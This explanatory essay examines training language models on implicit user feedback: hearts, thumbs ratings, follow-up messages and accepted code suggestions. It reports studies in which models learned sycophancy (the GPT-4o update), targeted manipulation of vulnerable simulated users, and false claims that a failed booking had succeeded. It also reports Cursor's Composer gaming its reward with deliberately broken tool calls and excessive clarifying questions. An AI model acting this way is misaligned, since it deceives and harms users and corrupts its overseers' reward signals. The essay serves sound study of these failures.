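Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid having to sort messages into praise and complaints. Their method gives the model the user's next message as a hint, then measures how the hint changes the probability of each word, or part of a word, in the earlier answer:

signal = log(probability with the hint / probability without it)

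Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The chatbot says yes but adds an explanation, and the user complains. Suppose the first word of the explanation had a probability of 0.60 without the complaint as a hint and 0.15 with it. The signal is the natural logarithm of 0.15/0.60, or about −1.39, so training makes the explanation less likely. The "yes" fits the complaint, so its probability should change little or even rise.

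Researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. Its scores also rose on two benchmarks that don't use a model as the judge: from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as format requirements, and from 62.5 to 63.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 per cent on difficult maths and coding questions.

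These gains are modest, but they are better evidence that the follow-up messages are useful because they don't come from imitating a stronger model's rewritten answers. The training data still included other models' writing, since the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

The method does not solve the problem of users praising harmful answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, it trains the model to satisfy the user in the conversation. If that user praises a jailbreak, the hint could make the harmful answer more likely.

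The method can in principle update a model after every message, but the WildChat results come from stored conversations. The researchers used simulated users to test continual adaptation to individual preferences, and these users' follow-up messages may be clearer and more consistent than those of real people.

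## Reaction buttons as a reward in deployed chatbots

A heart or a thumbs-up is easier to collect than a follow-up message because the product only has to log which answer got which symbol, and no software has to work out whether the user was pleased. Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained chatbots on such reactions and released them to users.

### How Meta chose the heart

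Han and colleagues compared the heart, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in Meta's chatbot. They wanted a signal related to long-term satisfaction, so they checked which reactions predicted that a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for several measures of first-day use, such as the number of prompts each person sent. Hearts had the strongest positive association with returning, thumbs-up had a weaker positive association, and thumbs-down had a negative one.

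This analysis compares different people. Someone who enjoys talking to chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, whatever the answers are like. The analysis therefore doesn't show that answers which attract more hearts would make the same person more likely to return.

The researchers then trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. A message with a heart counted as 1 and a message without one as 0. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10 per cent in the training data. At the natural rate, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages.

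On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a random message with a heart higher than a random message without one 85 per cent of the time. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, and hearts are more common in some kinds of conversation, such as emotional chats. The model could therefore do well partly by recognising the kind of conversation, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

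Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on single answers can learn to choose between two. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 otherwise. The resulting reward model was only about 3 per cent less accurate at choosing between paired answers than one trained on full pairs. Learning from hearts is harder, because the prompt can strongly predict whether an answer receives one. In this test, each prompt was equally likely to supply a preferred or a rejected answer, so it gave no clue to the label.

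### Predicting hearts for ten chatbot versions

A better test used the same 10,000 prompts for ten versions of the chatbot, so the kind of conversation could not explain differences in the scores. Across the versions, the average reward-model score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions in live tests. With only ten versions, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.80 to 0.99, which still indicates a strong relationship.

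This correlation is evidence that the reward model predicts hearts, but not that hearts measure satisfaction. Even if people only gave hearts to say goodnight, a model that predicted those hearts perfectly would have a correlation of 1.

Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block new versions that would get fewer hearts, but only alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that the score alone would mostly favour a positive tone. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the high correlation doesn't show what would happen once a chatbot was optimised for them.

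### The live test

The researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' preferences. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts per message | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
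|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety results come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts. Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4 and 16 per cent, which are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would make both percentages tiny without changing the model's preferences. The gaps between scores are more informative, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts them into preference rates. A gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52 per cent of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56 per cent. The loss of helpfulness therefore looks modest, although people didn't rate these answers directly.

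The increases in hearts are less certain than the published significance test suggests. With a million prompts per version, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the other two versions about 1,100 and 1,280. The test treated every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts and give many hearts. The 9.7 per cent increase had a p-value of 0.034 and would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level if this clustering raised the variance by about 17 per cent. The 28 per cent increase is much more secure, since the variance would have to be about nine times as large for it to lose significance.

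Another problem is that the published results use hearts per message, a rate that can rise simply because conversations get shorter. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close the conversation. Suppose 1,000 conversations of ten messages each produce ten hearts, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the conversations shrink to eight messages and still produce ten hearts, the rate rises by 25 per cent, to 0.125 per cent. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem. The results also don't show whether more users came back, which was the reason for choosing hearts.

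### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Users often end a pleasant chat with a heart, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one in the training data. Training on hearts taught the chatbot to say goodbye, sometimes at absurd moments. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the version with the highest weight on hearts kept replying "bye".

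However, these farewells account for little of the increase in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points in that version. If the extra farewells were twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2 per cent, far less than the 28 per cent increase. A filter that blocked the word would therefore leave most of the increase.

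Much of the rest may come from a more cheerful tone. The heart-trained versions used more positive language and more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answer length barely changed because the researchers had made sure the reward model gave little weight to it, a sensible precaution that addressed only a bias they already knew about.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but they often can't check the facts. The model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead, but safety violations still rose slightly.

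One suggested remedy is to reward hearts only when an answer has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores together. A chatbot could then no longer make up for an unhelpful answer with a warm goodbye. But this would not stop it from adding flattery to a helpful answer or making factual errors that the helpfulness model misses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs ratings contributed to a more visible failure at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

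The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. This assessment was early and OpenAI published no figures, so it isn't known how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

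Several checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off and had concerns about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

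The live test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because its measures included thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, sycophancy would raise both the training reward and the test score. The testers' judgement was less precise, but it didn't depend on the same ratings.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the live test results look good. It also planned pre-release trials with users who volunteer to give feedback.

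OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Return visits are an obvious measure, but people might also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

### Which conversations get a thumbs-up

Research on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, provides direct evidence that users can approve of answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make important personal decisions for them. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' claims that people were conspiring against them.

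Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users had acted or made judgements against their own values, but the signs of this often included expressions of regret. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reflect some harms that users notice, but users can't rate a conversation down for giving them a false belief they don't know they have.

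These results don't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users also chose whether to rate, so the sample doesn't represent all conversations.

Explicit labels may not remove the problem either. In a separate test with synthetic prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored riskier answers higher. The thumbs ratings may partly reflect a general human desire for validation, which paid annotators can share.

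### Training on simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot might do to get good ratings. Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developers had already trained for safety, talked to users played by language models in four settings. After each round, the researchers used KTO to train it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

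In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to nudge undecided users towards harmful actions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

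In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy got the best ratings, since encouraging everyone would have displeased the other 98 per cent. The chatbot could identify the vulnerable users from descriptions of their character, which typically implied that they were gullible or dependent on it. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that users were gullible.

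Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contained nothing that would trigger the harmful advice. An average satisfaction score would also look good.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the error and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

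The experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how often real users do so. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose settings where they expected problems. They call one setting unrealistic because users who took harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. Real vulnerable users may be harder to identify, and their ratings may be less consistent. But a deployed chatbot may have far more information about its users from earlier conversations than a short description would provide. Paid annotators are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

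### Silence is not disapproval

Even if every heart is sincere, training on hearts has a more basic problem: they provide positive examples but no definite negative ones. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0. That is correct for predicting hearts but not for measuring satisfaction, since users must have liked many of the 999 messages in a thousand that got none. A thumbs-down does provide a negative example, but most answers get neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down.

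Some users are also more likely than others to react, and some answers are more likely to get a reaction. *Working with AI* (2025), an analysis of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, notes that thumbs ratings may misrepresent success on different tasks if the people who do some tasks are more critical than the people who do others. The study therefore also used a language model to judge whether the chatbot had completed each task.

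ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues' method for learning from answers that users copy, is designed to correct for both missing negatives and uneven reaction rates. It divides answers into four groups by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to react.

| Did the user like the answer? | Was the user inclined to react? | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reaction |
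| No | Yes | Silence |
| Yes | No | Silence |
| No | No | Silence |

Three of the four groups look identical in the log, so the method estimates how likely each silent answer is to belong to each group. Let p be the probability that the user liked an answer and t the probability that the user was inclined to react. Then

P(liked | silence) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The numerator is the probability that the user liked the answer but was not inclined to react, and the denominator is the probability of no reaction for any reason. In the earlier example, users liked 60 per cent of the factual answers and 60 per cent of the small talk, but copied 50 per cent of the factual answers they liked and only 5 per cent of the small talk they liked. The formula therefore puts the chance that the user liked an uncopied answer at 43 per cent for factual answers and 59 per cent for small talk.

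Training treats each silent answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in these proportions. Of the factual answers, 30 per cent were copied and count as fully liked. The other 70 per cent each count as 43 per cent liked, which adds another 30 percentage points and brings the total to 60 per cent, the true share. In practice, p and t are unknown, so the method trains a separate small network to estimate each. It repeatedly divides up the silent answers using the current estimates and trains both networks on the result.

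### Can the method separate liking from reacting?

Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. But those probabilities depend on p and t, which the method is meant to learn, so the proof doesn't show that it will learn the right values.

The log records only how often people react, which is p × t. A reaction rate of 3 per cent could mean that 60 per cent of users like the small talk and 5 per cent of those users copy it, or that 6 per cent like it and half of them copy it. If the first pair of values is correct but the networks start with the second, the formula gives about 3.1 per cent as the share of silent answers that users liked. Adding the copied answers brings the total to 6 per cent of all answers, so the next round of training repeats the mistake.

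Search engines can solve a similar problem in click data by showing the same result at different ranks. ImplicitRM gives both of its networks the same information about the prompt and answer, so it has no comparable way to separate the two probabilities. Whether it finds the right values may depend on the starting point and on which patterns each network happens to learn.

The method also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, liking the answer doesn't make a user more likely to react. This seems unlikely, since a delighted user has more reason to press a button than a mildly satisfied one. The method further assumes that every reaction means approval. Wang and colleagues list accidental clicks as an exception, and a heart sent only to say goodbye would be another.

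### Results on simulated reactions

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of explicit labels, which they converted into simulated reactions. They then measured how well each method's predictions matched the original labels on new examples. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
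|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM did far better than counting silence as dislike on all three datasets, but its advantage over the best rivals was much smaller. Counting silence as dislike had a higher R² than four rivals on HelpSteer and two on PKU-SafeRLHF. On mean absolute error, some rivals beat it on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

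The simulation may not have tested the problem of uneven reaction rates. According to the paper's appendix, the inclination to react depended only on whether the label was positive, and the researchers hid or revealed positive reactions at random to control how common they were. This procedure would not make people more likely to react to a factual answer than to small talk they liked equally. The procedure also breaks the method's assumption that liking and the inclination to react are unrelated.

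Wang and colleagues report that the method got worse when they stopped training the network that estimates t, with R² on PKU-SafeRLHF falling from 0.787 to 0.646. They take this as evidence that users' inclination to react varies between answers. But a network frozen during training may give bad estimates, which would lower the score even if the inclination were the same for every answer.

In a final experiment, the researchers used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ImplicitRM responded safely to 92.6 per cent of HarmBench requests, as judged by a language model. The best competing method reached 90.6 per cent, and the model trained with silence counted as dislike reached 83.8 per cent. The simulated users liked answers that human annotators and safety data had marked as less harmful. Real users often dislike refusals,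 as Meta found, so a method that recovered their preferences perfectly could make a chatbot less safe.

Reactions were also much more frequent in the tests, where at least 10 per cent of liked answers got one, than they are for Meta's chatbot. If Meta's users like 60 per cent of messages and give hearts to 0.1 per cent, they react to only about 0.17 per cent of the messages they like. By the formula above, a missing heart then lowers the chance that the user liked a message from 60 per cent to 59.96 per cent, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

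A developer could get better evidence by showing the heart button more prominently to randomly chosen users. This would change how often people react without changing the answers, much as moving a search result changes how often people see it. Asking a small random sample of users to rate an answer would be more direct and would provide the negative examples that hearts lack. Either approach would still measure only what users like, so the developer would need separate checks for accuracy and safety.

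## Accepted code suggestions as labels of useful code

Code suggestions are easier to check than chatbot answers because people can run code. Researchers can measure how long a programmer took to finish a task and whether the result passed its tests. They can then see whether a behavioural proxy predicts either outcome. The usual proxy is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept.

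In a typical editor, a suggestion appears in grey at the cursor when the programmer pauses. Pressing Tab inserts it, and pressing Escape or typing something else dismisses it. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training on such data with open-source software, the editor reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Every suggestion is therefore labelled as accepted or rejected, which heart reactions can't provide. But some rejections only mean that the programmer didn't respond, so a suggestion gets the same label whether the programmer was answering the phone or read the code and disliked it.

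Programmers also change or delete code after accepting it. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) tracked suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, for up to ten minutes after acceptance. The table shows the averages for 2,047 users over four weeks.

| Event | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Suggestion shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 |
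| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Accepted and unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |
| Accepted and at most partly edited after ten minutes | 382 |

Users accepted 27 per cent of the suggestions they saw. Ten minutes later, fewer than half of the accepted suggestions were unchanged, but about three-quarters had less than a third of their text edited.

### What Copilot users said about their productivity

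Ziegler and colleagues worked at GitHub, which makes Copilot. In early 2022, they emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the tool's free preview and matched 2,047 replies to usage logs. Users rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into one productivity score.

Of the main usage measures, the acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score, at 0.24. This weak correlation accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions that were still intact after ten minutes had no correlation with the score.

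The researchers had expected persistence to do better. They propose that a rough suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites it. The result also depends on how persistence is calculated. They measured it as a share of accepted suggestions, so someone who accepts one suggestion a month and keeps it scores 100 per cent. When they counted surviving suggestions as a share of all those shown, the correlation was 0.17 for intact suggestions and 0.22 for those with at most partial edits, which is almost as high as for acceptance itself.

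Like Meta's analysis of hearts, this study compares different people, so the correlation doesn't show that a model with a higher acceptance rate would make the same person more productive.

Acceptance also varies with circumstances. American users accepted 21.2 per cent of suggestions during working hours and 23.5 per cent at weekends. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) links acceptance to longer pauses between suggestions and to the project's past acceptance rate. A company that compares this month's rate with last month's may therefore be measuring a change in who was coding and when. Randomly assigning users to models avoids this problem.

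### Faster work with less popular suggestions

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared acceptance with measured performance. They analysed data from 243 people, mostly computer science students, who each had 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as possible from a set of 17. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. Some participants had no AI help, some got suggestions as they typed, and others could ask a chatbot. The researchers assigned people at random, except for a GPT-4o group they added later.

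Three models appeared in both suggestion and chat form. The acceptance rates below come from the suggestion groups. The times combine both forms and are relative to the 400 seconds per task that people took without AI.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |
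| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | −64 seconds |

Ranking the models by how often participants accepted their suggestions gave the same order as ranking them by participants' ratings, but not the same order as ranking them by how fast participants worked. CodeLlama-34b's suggestions were accepted least often, yet participants using it worked almost as fast as those using GPT-3.5. A developer choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have picked the one that saved participants no time.

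However, this is only one reversal among three models, and chance could explain it. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and neither was the time CodeLlama-34b saved compared with no AI (p = 0.12). The clearest evidence that the larger model was better is that people in the chat groups finished tasks 23 per cent faster with it than with the smaller one. No form of AI help significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. The study shows that acceptance can fail to match performance, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

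Participants' comments suggest a reason for the low acceptance rate. More than half of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's suggestions complained that the model lacked context, and some said it wrote in the wrong programming language. Suggestions in the wrong language are easy to dismiss, so they may lower the acceptance rate a lot while taking up very little of the programmer's time.

Persistence matched the times better. Over the first minute, accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. But people accepted so few of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions that they may have accepted only the obviously good ones, which would raise its persistence without making the model more useful.

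People were also 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion when they had asked for it with a keyboard shortcut. Some of that difference must come from people wanting help at that moment. A company could therefore raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer unrequested suggestions, even if the suggested code stayed the same.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The Copilot study relied on users' judgements of their own productivity, which a later trial gives good reason to doubt. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly decided for each of the 246 tasks whether AI tools were allowed.

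Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had predicted before starting that AI would cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The developers recorded their own working time, so even the measured result depends on self-reports, although most also recorded their screens. Noting how long a task took is still much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be slow (predicted and actual times correlated at about 0.6), but they were wrong about the tool's effect.

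The Copilot correlation can still be informative. If everyone overestimated their speed by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same, because it depends only on differences between people. But it would be inflated if people who accept more suggestions overestimated their speed by more. Enthusiasm for the tool could easily cause this, and a trial with 16 developers is too small to rule it out. Some participants also said that working with AI took less effort, so people who call themselves more productive may partly mean that the work felt easier.

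The trial tested early-2025 tools on large, mature projects, and developers mostly used chat and agents rather than suggestions at the cursor. METR, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, started a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). With AI, ten returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks and 47 new developers took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

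METR considers these results unreliable because of selection bias. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The study probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true time savings were larger. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but still evidence that developers can misjudge a tool they have used for many hours.

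Later evidence also suggests that self-reports can overstate the benefits of coding assistants. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, found more neutral and negative results among objective measures than among perceived ones. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported speed-up was threefold, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

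### Training a model to know when to stay quiet

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains directly on acceptance. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each one ends with a suggestion that the user accepts or rejects, or with no suggestion at all. The company gives a simplified version of the reward:

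| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the user has a probability p of accepting, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25 per cent. When p is 40 per cent, showing the suggestion gains 0.15 on average, and when p is 10 per cent, it loses 0.15.

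More generally, if an acceptance is worth g and a rejection costs c, showing the suggestion pays when

p > c / (g + c)

Suppose an accepted suggestion saves six seconds and a rejected one wastes two. The threshold is 2/(6 + 2), or 25 per cent. If half of the accepted suggestions later turn out to save nothing, the average saving falls to three seconds and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. The right threshold depends on what happens after the user accepts a suggestion, which the simplified reward leaves out. Cursor presents 25 per cent as an example and doesn't derive it from measured time savings. Its real reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size.

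To train the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probability of each action according to its reward:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log probability of the action)

An accepted suggestion has a positive reward, so training makes it more likely in similar code. A rejected one becomes less likely, which leaves more probability for other suggestions and for showing nothing, since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1.

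The formula requires data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This deals with one cause of over-optimisation, because the training data reflects the model's current outputs. But the data still records only whether users accepted or rejected each suggestion. If the model learned to write code that looked right but wasn't, training on each new batch would reinforce this.

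### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Cursor says the new model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions and has a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase and both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. The main change would be about 210 fewer rejected suggestions.

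Programmers may well welcome fewer suggestions, since participants in RealHumanEval complained that frequent ones broke their concentration. But the higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better code. If the old model had withheld 21 per cent of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, its acceptance rate would have risen by 27 per cent. No model can predict rejections perfectly, so the new one probably also made suggestions that were better, or at least easier to accept. Cursor reports no effect on working time, bugs or how long accepted code survived.

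Filtering can also withhold suggestions that people would have used. *Mellum* (2025), which describes a completion model for JetBrains' code editors, pairs the acceptance rate with the ratio of completed code, the share of all characters in the editor that came from completions. In live tests for *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a filter raised the acceptance rate but lowered the ratio of completed code. The filter saved time overall only if the interruptions it prevented would have taken more time than the missing code would have saved, and neither measure shows whether this was so.

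Ziegler and colleagues warned that the acceptance rate could be raised more crudely by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves in turn. Suppose users accept 27 of 100 suggestions. After the cut, they accept 54 halves and still reject 73, because they never see the second half of a suggestion once they have rejected the first. The acceptance rate rises from 27 to 43 per cent, but programmers get the same code with more key presses. The researchers therefore recommend the acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model, but not for changes to how suggestions work.

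*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes four rounds of live tests with 14 candidate models, which GitHub trained partly to avoid poor suggestions. The second round showed that a candidate could match the existing benchmarks and have clean live-test results without being ready for release. The team later added another benchmark.

### How Cursor's agent avoided bad rewards

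By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole requests by editing files and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. They also report that, in a live test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, but they give no confidence intervals. Response times also fell by about 10 per cent, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

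During training, Composer learned two ways to increase its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail.

The arithmetic is the same as for withheld suggestions. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the model has a 30 per cent chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 earned by a broken call. A completion model is often right to show nothing, because the programmer didn't ask for anything, but an agent that does nothing has failed at its task. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

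In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who want to get work done will object. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet, because users can't object to faults they haven't noticed. Both of these tricks left obvious traces, such as broken commands and missing edits, but other faults may not.

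### Bugs that nobody sees at the time

A security flaw is one such fault. Suppose a suggestion builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor types on a website. It works in every ordinary test, but an attacker could type a command and read the whole database. If the programmer accepts the suggestion, still has the code ten minutes later and sends no complaint, then acceptance, persistence and follow-up messages would all label it a success. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures, including task time and hidden tests, don't cover insecure code either.

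Accepted suggestions also create problems for people who never saw them. A study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, reported in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, linked agents that work alongside the developer to 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more software releases. There was a similar gap for autocomplete. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard paper in which developers with AI produced 30 per cent more code, with no significant increase in completed software. The average review time rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days, and the AI-generated code needed substantially more corrections.

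Neither study measured acceptance, and slow reviews don't prove that the code was bad, since reviewers may have had more of it to read. But the programmer who accepts a suggestion saves some typing, while a colleague has to review the code and someone else may have to maintain it for years. Even if programmers judged perfectly which suggestions were useful to them, their acceptances wouldn't reflect that work.

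A company could follow accepted code through review and later bug fixes, and use the results as reference labels. It would be hard to trace a bug to one suggestion after several people had edited the file. The process would also be slow, which is a problem when models are retrained often. If a security flaw took six months to be discovered, a company that updated its model every two hours would have trained more than 2,000 newer versions in that time.
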